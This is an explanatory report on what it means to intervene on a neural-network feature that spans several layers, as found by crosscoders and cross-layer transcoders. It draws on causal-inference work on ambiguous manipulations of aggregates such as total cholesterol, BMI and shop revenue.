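# What it means to intervene on a feature that spans several layers of a network

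## What is a feature that spans several layers?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers describe those numbers in terms of features, which are properties of a text, such as "this word names a US state", that the network appears to represent internally. To check that a feature plays the role they think it plays, they intervene on it by strengthening, weakening or removing it while the network runs, and see how the output changes.

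Setting a feature's strength is an easy experiment to describe when the feature sits in one layer. But many features seem to span several layers, the network's successive processing steps, and researchers still treat each as a single feature with a single strength. Whether "setting" such a feature specifies a definite experiment is partly a question about causation and partly about how these networks work. Most of them are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

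### The residual stream

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In small models $d$ is in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running vector that enters layer $\ell$ (there is one for each token position), and $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what layer $\ell$ computes from it. First an attention block brings in information from other token positions, and then an MLP block (a "multi-layer perceptron", a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as does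 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Applying the equation over and over gives

$$h_\ell = h_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1} f_k(h_k)$$

so the vector at any depth is the original token vector $h_1$ plus the outputs of all the layers before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. In the idiom that has stuck since, a layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel things, by adding the negative of what they read.

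"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also points out that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the network would behave the same. So there is no particular reason to expect the 417th number in the vector to mean anything, which is why interpretability researchers look for directions instead.

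### Features as directions

On the usual picture a feature is a direction $\phi_i$ in the $d$-dimensional space of activations, and the activation on a given input is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the feature's strength on that input. The projection $\phi_i^\top h$ estimates it, and adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to $h$ should push the network's behaviour towards what the feature represents. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that works in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers refusal (a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests), the network may represent refusal in several layers and components, and finding one direction that works does not rule out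 others.

Many researchers also suppose that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, which is called the superposition hypothesis. If it holds, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. They overlap slightly, so researchers have to disentangle them. The hypothesis is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most individual neurons can be understood without disentangling. The feature-editing tools this report discusses were nevertheless developed from the superposition hypothesis.

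The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder (the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$) turns the activation $h_\ell$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder ($W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$) then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths, and $\hat h_\ell$ is its attempt. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that feature $i$ contributes when it is active. Training minimises

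$$\lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The result is a description of each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. It need not be the only good one: different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition.

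### A network run as a causal model

"Intervene" has an exact meaning here, taken from the theory of causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of that theory for neural networks, in which a causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$ in Judea Pearl's notation, replaces the mechanism for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

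One of their examples has two variables. $X$ is a digit whose mechanism always gives 0, and $Y$ is true exactly when $X$ is greater than 5. Without an intervention, the model gives $X = 0$ and $Y$ false. Under $do(Y = \text{true})$, $Y$ becomes true and $X$ stays at 0, because the intervention cuts the link from $X$ to $Y$ and the model has no link from $Y$ to $X$. Setting $Y$ to true gives no evidence that $X$ is above 5, although observing that $Y$ is true would.

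A network run fits this definition exactly. The variables are the activations, and the mechanism of each is the arithmetic that produces it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a numerical example of an intervention on a toy network. On the input [0, 1], the network's two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first hidden unit to 1.34 and computing the rest as usual changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". In a transformer, $do(h_\ell = v)$ means running layers 1 to $\ell - 1$ as usual, replacing the vector they produce with $v$, and running the remaining layers on $v$.

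As Geiger and colleagues stress, an experimenter can measure and set every low-level variable in a network with perfect precision. People who study economies or brains can rarely do this, so they use crude instruments and hope that an intervention changes only what they meant to change. In a network, any vagueness about an intervention on a feature must therefore come from the feature, not the equipment.

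A feature at a single layer introduces very little. Suppose $\phi$ is a direction of length 1 and the experimenter wants its strength to be $c$. The edit

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + (c - \phi^\top h_\ell)\,\phi$$

makes the projection exactly $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $\phi$ untouched. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes feature interventions in this way: rotate the hidden vector into new coordinates, fix the coordinates of interest, and keep the rest. For feature $i$ of an SAE the matching edit adds $(c - z_i)\,d_i$ to $h_\ell$. It is a little less tidy, because the decoder vectors overlap and the encoder, applied to the edited vector, may not return exactly $c$. But the edit has an obvious location, namely the one layer on which the SAE was fitted.

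### Why one feature may belong to many layers

Most of the argument for multi-layer features comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024).

The simplest reason a feature spans several layers is that a layer's output stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, so a feature that appears at layer 6 may well still be there at layer 12. Separate SAEs at each layer will then each find it again. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards, the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Over those five layers, per-layer SAEs list features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, which makes 13 entries where a better description would have three.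 The entries are also joined by many causal arrows, most of which only link a feature to itself one layer later.

A feature may also be the joint work of several layers. Write out two consecutive layers:

$$h_{\ell+2} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell) + f_{\ell+1}\big(h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

If what layer $\ell$ adds makes little difference to layer $\ell+1$, the last term is close to $f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$, and the two layers behave almost like parallel branches with the same input. They can then split a one-step computation, each contributing part of the result, so that neither layer's output contains the whole feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They expect it where a model has more layers than the computation has steps, which must be common in deep models.

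The remaining possibility is amplification, in which one layer produces the feature by itself and later layers read it and add more of it. This looks much like joint construction, since the feature grows over several layers in both cases. The causal difference is that the later contributions depend on the earlier one only in amplification.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that covers many layers at once. For one token position, its encoder adds up evidence from every layer:

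$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$L$ is the number of layers it covers, $h_\ell$ the activation at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ a separate encoder matrix for that layer, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ a shared offset. The list $z$ again holds the feature strengths, but now there is one list for the whole stack, so feature $i$ has a single strength $z_i$. The decoder goes back to the separate layers:

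$$\hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Each layer has its own decoder matrix and offset, so feature $i$ has $L$ decoder vectors $d_i^1, \dots, d_i^L$, the matching columns of those matrices. They may differ in length and point in different directions. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert$$

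The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is a penalty, again weighted by $\lambda$, that adds up each feature's strength times the total length of its decoder vectors. Every layer a feature contributes to therefore increases the penalty, and a feature doesn't have to contribute to more than one.

Lindsey and colleagues observe that a crosscoder treats features at different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same data, whatever their directions. Earlier dictionary work by Yun and colleagues instead used having the same direction as the criterion.

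In the basic version the encoder reads from every layer, including layers later than some of those it reconstructs, so $z_i$ does not correspond to any moment in the network's forward computation. The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, removes that oddity. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows. Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream only there:

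$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell\big)$$

Here $z_\ell$ lists the strengths of the features that belong to layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a threshold and leaves larger values alone. The target of reconstruction is $y_\ell$, the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, and features from that layer and all earlier ones contribute to it:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

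The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors through which features read at layer $k$ contribute to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. For three layers the sum comes to

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat y_1 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to1} z_1\\
\hat y_2 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to2} z_1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to2} z_2\\
\hat y_3 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to3} z_1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to3} z_2 + W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to3} z_3
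\end{aligned}$$

which is why people call the decoder triangular. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty, $\lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh(c\, \lVert D_{\ell,i} \rVert\, z_{\ell,i})$. In it $z_{\ell,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $D_{\ell,i}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors laid end to end, and $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off.

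Ameisen and colleagues built CLTs to stand in for a model's MLPs so they could trace how features cause one another. On an 18-layer model, their largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream and a CLT both have decoder vectors indexed by layer, but these vectors describe different quantities. The stream at layer $\ell$ contains everything earlier layers added, so the crosscoder's $d_i^\ell$ describes how much of the feature is present at that layer. The CLT's decoder vector describes how much the MLP at that layer adds.

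### What a crosscoder found in an 18-layer model

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a clearly lower loss. This suggests that much of the structure repeats across layers, so a shared dictionary can represent it once. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

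They then plotted the length of the decoder vector at each layer for 50 randomly chosen features, scaled so that each feature's longest vector had length 1. Most features peaked at a particular layer and faded on both sides of it, sometimes suddenly but more often gradually, and many kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. The team also restricted each feature to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers and varied $K$ from 1 to 18. The loss changed fairly evenly, with no point at which adding more layers seemed to stop helping.

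A typical feature's direction also drifted substantially between layers, even where the feature stayed strong, though its decoder vectors at different layers were still much more alike than chance would predict. Some features kept the same direction for as long as they lasted, and at least one persisted through the whole model while its direction changed quickly. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that the layers do more than passively carry features forward.

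These results were preliminary, and the team asked readers to treat them like a talk at a lab meeting. They don't establish what causes the gradual growth. Cross-layer superposition would produce it, but so would amplification, and the team says that decoder lengths can't be used to distinguish the two. Decoder lengths also describe only the output side of the dictionary. On the input side, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that a standard crosscoder feature's strength depends on only one or two layers on average.

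Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This need not contradict the earlier finding of drift, because a vector could have much the same effect at layers 10 and 20 even if the network represents the feature with a somewhat different vector at each. But the result makes it less safe to assume that every layer encodes features in its own way.

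### Setting the feature to 5

Suppose a feature for US states has strength 2 on some input, and an experimenter wants to know what the network would do if the strength were 5. If the feature comes from an SAE at layer 9, the experimenter adds $3d_i$ to the residual stream at layer 9 and lets the later layers run.

Suppose an experimenter wants to raise a feature's strength from 2 to 5, and the feature comes from a crosscoder over 18 layers. It has 18 decoder vectors, which differ in length and direction. The experimenter could add three times the decoder vector only at the layer where the feature peaks, and let the other layers respond. They could also add three times the matching vector at every layer, or only from the peak onwards. Or they could ignore the decoder and shift the activations at one layer until the encoder outputs 5. The encoder calculates that single number from the activation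 vectors at all 18 layers, so if each vector has 1,000 entries, "strength 5" is one equation in 18,000 unknowns. The strength of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature is read at only one layer, but the feature still contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

$do(X = x)$ had a clear meaning because $X$ had its own mechanism, which the intervention could delete. But no step in the network computes the strength of a multi-layer feature. The network computes the 18 vectors, and setting the feature to 5 does not determine what any one of them should be.

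## When is it ambiguous to set the value of an aggregate?

The problem of setting an 18-layer feature to 5 also comes up outside neural networks. The feature's strength is an aggregate variable, which means that the values of its parts determine it, but different combinations of those values can give the same strength. Total cholesterol, body mass index and gross domestic product are also aggregate variables, and researchers in causal inference have worked out fairly precisely when it makes sense to talk about "the effect" of setting one. Most of their results assume that the parts don't affect one another, but the layers of a network do.

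### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) points out that theories of causation generally assume that, when you set exactly one variable, it doesn't matter how you set it. The paper gives a hypothetical case in which it does matter. Researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

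In the numerical version, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either Low or High. HDL is High in 20% of people and LDL is High in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is Low if both are Low, High if both are High, and Medium otherwise. HDL also raises the risk of Disease 1, and LDL raises the risk of Disease 2. Spirtes and Scheines consider two sets of numbers for heart disease, one in which HDL and LDL have opposing effects and one in which they have the same effect.

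| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease (opposed effects) | Heart disease (same effect) | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease, and someone sets total cholesterol to Medium. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if they do this with HDL High and LDL Low, but 0.8 if they do it with HDL Low and LDL High. The rate in the population is 0.484, so setting total cholesterol to Medium might cut the risk to about a fifth of that rate or raise it by about two thirds.

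Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it assigns to a variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causal variables. Here only Medium is ambiguous, because more than one combination gives Medium, while Low and High each have only one. More data about the population wouldn't help, because the effect on heart disease depends on which combination produces Medium, and the instruction doesn't specify one.

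In the column where the two kinds of cholesterol have the same effect, setting the total to Medium is exactly as ambiguous as before, but the probability of heart disease is 0.3 either way. Spirtes and Scheines therefore say that the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on Disease 1 is indeterminate, since the risk is 0.9 if HDL is the High one and 0.2 if LDL is.

So an aggregate can be a good cause to study for one outcome and a bad one for another, in the same system. According to *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, many philosophers and practitioners have therefore adopted the constraint that $X$ is suitable for investigating an effect on $Y$ only if there are well-defined interventions on $X$ *with respect to* $Y$. In a language model, all the ways of setting a feature to 5 might have the same effect on the probability of one next token but different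 effects on the probability of another.

### Answering the question anyway

If someone asks what Medium cholesterol does to heart disease in the opposed-effects case, Spirtes and Scheines see four possible replies. The most informative is the whole range, "0.1 or 0.8". A Bayesian could instead put probabilities on the two realisations (the particular settings of the parts) and average over them. If the realisation with HDL High has probability $p$, the risk comes to

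$$0.1\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)$$

which is 0.45 at even odds. If the two realisations occur in the proportions found among people who already have Medium cholesterol (0.12 to 0.32), it is about 0.61. One could also just reply "can't tell". Or one could give a single number such as 0.1 and leave it at that, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading because it hides the fact that another manipulation to Medium could have a completely different result.

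A randomised trial gives a misleading answer when the intervention on an aggregate is ambiguous. Suppose a drug produces Medium cholesterol by making HDL High and LDL Low. Randomisation ensures that the people who get the drug don't differ systematically from those who don't, so the trial correctly finds a risk of 0.1, as will every repetition with the same drug. A trial of a drug that works through LDL will find 0.8 just as reliably. Both results are correct for the drug tested, but neither trial's data show that the risk depends on how the drug produced Medium cholesterol. Finding that out requires measuring HDL and LDL separately or producing Medium cholesterol in a second way.

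We can think of the missing information as what stays fixed. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that two cholesterol drugs might both change the total, one by changing LDL alone and the other while leaving the difference between LDL and HDL fixed. Spirtes also gives the example of two particles at positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, which we can describe equally well by $C = 2P_1 + P_2$ and $D = P_1 + 2P_2$. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then $C = 7$ and $D = 8$. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both $C$ and $D$, to 3 and 6. Lowering $C$ to 3 while keeping $D$ at 8 requires moving both particles. So whether an action changes "just one variable" depends on which other variables are in the description.

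Strictly speaking, setting the value is ambiguous even for a feature at a single layer, since many activation vectors have the same projection onto the feature's direction. The usual edit resolves this by the convention of holding fixed everything orthogonal to that direction. There is no equally obvious convention for a feature with 18 decoder vectors.

### Determinate effects are a special case

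Standard methods for inferring causes from data give us reason to doubt that the choice of realisation usually makes no difference. These methods assume faithfulness, which means that any statistical independence between two variables, conditional or not, is due to the structure of the causal graph rather than a numerical coincidence.

A determinate effect violates the usual faithfulness assumption. In the same-effect column, once you know someone's total cholesterol, learning their HDL and LDL tells you nothing more about their risk of heart disease. The causal graph does not imply this independence, since it has arrows from both HDL and LDL to heart disease. The independence holds only because two entries in the table both equal 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines therefore had to weaken the assumption to allow for determinate effects.

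The usual defence of faithfulness is that, in several common families of models, almost no parameter values violate it. By the same reasoning, an arbitrary aggregate will almost never have an exactly determinate effect. The effect may still be close enough to determinate for practical purposes, and some aggregates aren't arbitrary, since researchers may have picked them because they predict the outcome well. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that it doesn't matter how the aggregate's value is realised.

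Overlooking the parts can lead to wrong conclusions from observational data too. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the whole population, but not among people with Medium cholesterol. Exactly one of HDL and LDL is High in each of these people, so evidence that one is High is evidence that the other is not. With the numbers above, 49% of those with Disease 1 also have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without Disease 1. *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, shows that a standard search algorithm gets the causal direction backwards in this case. Two independent variables that become dependent given a third normally have the third as a common effect, so the algorithm infers that the two diseases cause total cholesterol.

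Spirtes and Scheines tabulate what can be reliably inferred from such data, with and without the assumption that manipulations are unambiguous. With the assumption, the methods yield the conclusion that manipulating total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, even though raising it through HDL increases the risk from 0.2 to 0.9. Without the assumption, the entry changes to "can't tell". For heart disease in the same-effect case, the methods correctly show either way that the effect of setting the total equals the rate of heart disease observed at that total.

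Casini and colleagues call an aggregate like this ill-defined relative to a set of variables. Total cholesterol is ill-defined alongside Disease 1, but it is well-defined if the only other variable is how much dairy someone eats (which affects LDL), because that variable isn't downstream of HDL or LDL. They also show that a pattern of independences isn't enough to detect an ill-defined variable. They instead look at the separate random shocks that reach each variable. Total cholesterol is probably a compound if every shock that reaches it also reaches one disease or the other.

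### The condition in the linear case

When effects are linear, there is an exact test for determinacy. Let the parts be $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and let the aggregate be a weighted total $A = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with positive weights. Suppose that raising part $i$ by one unit changes the outcome $Y$ by $e_i$. If an experimenter changes the parts by $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, then

$$\Delta A = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \Delta Y = \sum_i e_i s_i$$

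The effect of changing $A$ is determinate if, whenever two changes have the same $\Delta A$, they also have the same $\Delta Y$. The difference between two such changes is a change $t$ that leaves $A$ unchanged, so every $t$ with $\sum_i w_i t_i = 0$ must also have $\sum_i e_i t_i = 0$.

Suppose first that the experimenter may change the parts in any way at all. Then one possible $t$ raises part $i$ by $1/w_i$ and lowers part $j$ by $1/w_j$. This leaves $A$ where it was and changes $Y$ by

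$$\frac{e_i}{w_i} - \frac{e_j}{w_j}$$

which has to be zero. Since $i$ and $j$ could be any two parts, the ratio of effect to weight must be the same number $b$ for all of them. Conversely, if $e_i = b\,w_i$ for every part, then $\Delta Y = b\,\Delta A$ whatever the experimenter does. So with unrestricted changes, the effect of the aggregate is determinate if and only if the parts' effects are proportional to their weights.

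Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a more general version for geographical data, where the parts are places and the aggregates are averages over a zone, such as a county. It also covers experimenters who restrict themselves to some permitted set of changes $S$ (formally, a linear subspace). The condition is then that there is a number $b$ with

$$\sum_i e_i s_i = b \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

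This condition is easier to satisfy because it only has to hold for changes that someone might actually make. In the extreme case, the experimenter only moves the parts along one fixed direction $d$, by varying amounts. As long as moving along $d$ changes $A$, the effect per unit of $A$ is always determinate, with $b = \sum_i e_i d_i / \sum_i w_i d_i$. For example, the experimenter might only add multiples of a feature's decoder vectors at every layer.

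The catch is that $b$ depends on $d$. Huang's example is a zone with two places of equal weight. The outcome in the first place changes by 2 for each unit of the local cause, and the outcome in the second doesn't respond. There are many ways to lower the zone's average of the cause by 1:

| Change | Effect on the zone's average outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Lower both places by 1 | Falls by 1 |
| Lower only the first place by 2 | Falls by 2 |
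| Lower only the second place by 2 | No change |

An experimenter who always shifts both places equally will find a stable, repeatable effect of 1. This effect is real, but it is the effect of lowering the average evenly. Huang therefore advises analysts to state which interventions are permitted before they interpret a result about zones as the effect of an intervention.

If the effects aren't proportional to the weights, then with unlimited changes the ambiguity is total. The experimenter could lower the first place by $1 - k$ and the second by $1 + k$. The average still falls by 1, and the outcome falls by $1 - k$, which can be any number you like. Limiting the size of the change narrows the range. Write $e$ and $w$ for the vectors of effects and weights, and $e_\perp$ for the component of $e$ at right angles to $w$. Among all changes of length at most $r$ that change the aggregate by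 $a$, the change in the outcome lies in the range

$$a\,\frac{e \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \;\pm\; \lVert e_\perp \rVert \sqrt{r^2 - \frac{a^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}}$$

The first term is the effect of the shortest change that gives the aggregate its required value. The second is how much the result can vary with the choice of realisation, and it is zero for all $r$ only if $e$ is proportional to $w$. In the two-place example with $r = 2$, the formula gives a fall of between 0 and 2, which matches the table. Ambiguity is therefore a matter of degree. Setting an aggregate whose weights are roughly proportional to the effects has a roughly determinate effect, provided the intervention doesn't involve very large changes that mostly cancel in the total.

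When effects are nonlinear and the parts can change in any way, the corresponding condition is that the outcome depends on the parts only through the aggregate. The same-effect column for heart disease meets this condition, even though the risk rises by 0.2 from Low to Medium and by 0.5 from Medium to High.

### The direction of causation can depend on the realisation

In the examples so far, the realisation affects how large an effect is, or its sign. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a small model in which it affects which variable is the cause. There are four parts, with just two causal links:

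$$Y_1 = X_1, \qquad X_2 = Y_2$$

Here $X_1$ causes $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. The aggregate $\bar X$ is the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\bar Y$ is the average of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.

Suppose Alice can change only $X_1$ and $Y_1$. When she adds 2 to $X_1$, $\bar X$ rises by 1. $Y_1$ also rises by 2, so $\bar Y$ rises by 1. When she adds 2 to $Y_1$, $\bar Y$ rises by 1 but $\bar X$ does not change. She concludes that $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$. Bob can change only $X_2$ and $Y_2$, and by the same reasoning he concludes that $\bar Y$ causes $\bar X$. Someone who can change both $X_1$ and $X_2$ could add $2 + c$ to $X_1$ and subtract $c$ from $X_2$, for any $c$ they choose. This raises $\bar X$ by 1 and $\bar Y$ by $1 + c/2$.

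Alice and Bob agree about all four parts. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system itself. The causal direction between two features that span the same layers could be ambiguous in a similar way if an early part of each influences a later part of the other.

They propose to accept this and define causal direction relative to a stated set of elementary actions. $X$ causes $Y$ if each action either changes $X$ and preserves the relation between $X$ and $Y$, or leaves $X$ alone and changes the relation. Their example is an urn of blue and red balls in which the permitted actions are swapping a ball of either color for one of the other, adding a red ball, and removing a red ball. The swaps change the number of blue balls and keep the total constant, while adding or removing a red ball changes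 the total and leaves the number of blue balls alone. So by their definition the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the actions had instead included adding and removing blue balls, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue balls. They chose the example because its causal interpretation seems artificial, but it shows that the causal direction depends on which actions are on the list.

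The proposal is most useful when people can act in only a limited number of ways. A government, for example, has a few ways to influence gross domestic product, and they can be listed. But an experimenter with access to a neural network can write any vector at any layer, so the available actions don't narrow down the ways to set a feature's value. Any restriction has to come from the experimenter's choice of method.

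### Whether a relation looks confounded can depend on it too

Two variables are confounded if something else influences both, so that their correlation doesn't match what happens when you intervene. The standard check is whether $Y$ behaves the same when you set $X$ to a value as when you merely observe $X$ at that value. If it does, there is no sign of confounding. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) shows that for aggregates the result of this check depends on the realisation.

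They imagine two identical shops, each selling two products. Sales of the two products vary independently, and revenue is the sum of each product's sales times its price. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. For example, suppose the prices are 10 and 2 and the sales of both products have the same variance. In the ordinary sales records, an extra item sold is then on average half an item of each product, so revenue rises by an average of 6 per item.

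The owner of shop A sets total sales to a chosen level while keeping the mix of products that normally goes with that level, which Zhu and colleagues call the natural micro-realisation. Revenue rises by 6 per item, just as in the records, and the owner concludes that the relation between total sales and revenue is unconfounded. The owner of shop B leaves sales of the expensive product alone and adjusts the advertising for the cheap one until total sales reach the target. Every extra item is a cheap one, so revenue rises by 2 per item. Compared with this result, the 6 in the sales records looks like an overestimate due to some hidden common cause.

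There is no hidden common cause, because revenue depends only on the sales of the two products. For shop B, sales of the expensive product act as the confounder. They rise and fall with total sales in the records and they affect revenue, but shop B's experiment breaks their connection with the total. Someone who had only the totals couldn't tell this from ordinary confounding, though one could object that it is different because the "confounder" is part of the cause.

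The reverse can happen as well, which seems to me the more worrying result for anyone who relies on the check.

Suppose a promotion makes customers buy one item at full price and another at a discount. Promotions then influence both the number of full-price sales and the revenue, so their relation is confounded in the ordinary sense. But if full prices differ between products, an experimenter who raises total full-price sales can choose the mix of products so that revenue changes exactly as it does in the sales records. In the linear model with normally distributed variables that Zhu and colleagues analyse, this is possible whenever the variance of revenue at a given sales total is at least as large as the variance of the promotions' own contribution to revenue. It is impossible if all the full prices are equal, because the products' effects are then proportional to their weights and the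 mix has no influence on revenue. When the parts of an aggregate have unequal effects, agreement between observation and experiment therefore does not rule out a hidden common cause.

### The dispute over obesity

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem under different names. One of their conditions for causal inference, treatment-variation irrelevance, is that if a given treatment value can be produced in several ways, the differences between those ways must not affect the outcome. Otherwise there is no single answer to what would have happened to a person at that value.

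Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that observational studies of obesity and mortality fail a closely related condition, consistency. Consistency requires that a person's observed outcome is the one they would have had if someone had set their body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) to its actual value. They argue that the studies don't specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing, and that different ways of changing BMI may affect mortality differently. Exercise, diet, surgery and smoking can all lower someone's BMI by the same amount, but we wouldn't expect them to be equally good for survival.

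Judea Pearl disagrees with Hernán and Taubman. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), he takes them to imply that one should talk about the effects of things like lifestyle or soda consumption instead of the effects of obesity. He had already objected to this in 2015 on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He writes that denying that obesity has effects because interventions on it have side effects is like saying that "stars do not move because telescopes have imperfections". Researchers have to account for the side effects of practical interventions when they estimate an effect, but Pearl holds that the effect of obesity is defined independently of any such intervention.

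Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, examine what each side can justifiably claim, using the effect of obesity at age 20 on cancer by age 50 as an example. Suppose some causes of obesity affect cancer only through obesity. Then every intervention on those causes that produces the same obesity status has the same effect on cancer, and this effect equals that of $do(\text{obesity} = x)$. The version of the treatment is therefore irrelevant and doesn't need to be specified.

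Diet and exercise are different because they can also affect cancer directly. Exercising for 45 minutes a day or for 72 might keep someone equally lean but lead to different cancer risks. Here $do(\text{obesity} = x)$ captures only part of the intervention's effect, which in simple linear models is the part that goes through obesity. Etievant and Viallon add that if every modifiable cause of obesity also affects cancer directly, no clinical trial of those causes would measure the effect of obesity itself. This supports Hernán and Taubman's practical concern, but it also fits Pearl's view that the effect exists whether or not anyone can isolate it.

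However, all of this treats the different versions as different upstream causes of obesity. Pearl's $do$ operator suits that situation because it cuts the arrows into obesity, which removes any dependence on how obesity came about. In the cholesterol example, by contrast, HDL and LDL make up total cholesterol rather than cause it, and they, not the total, act on heart disease. Cutting the arrows into the total doesn't help, because someone still has to choose values for HDL and LDL before the model can predict the effect on heart disease.

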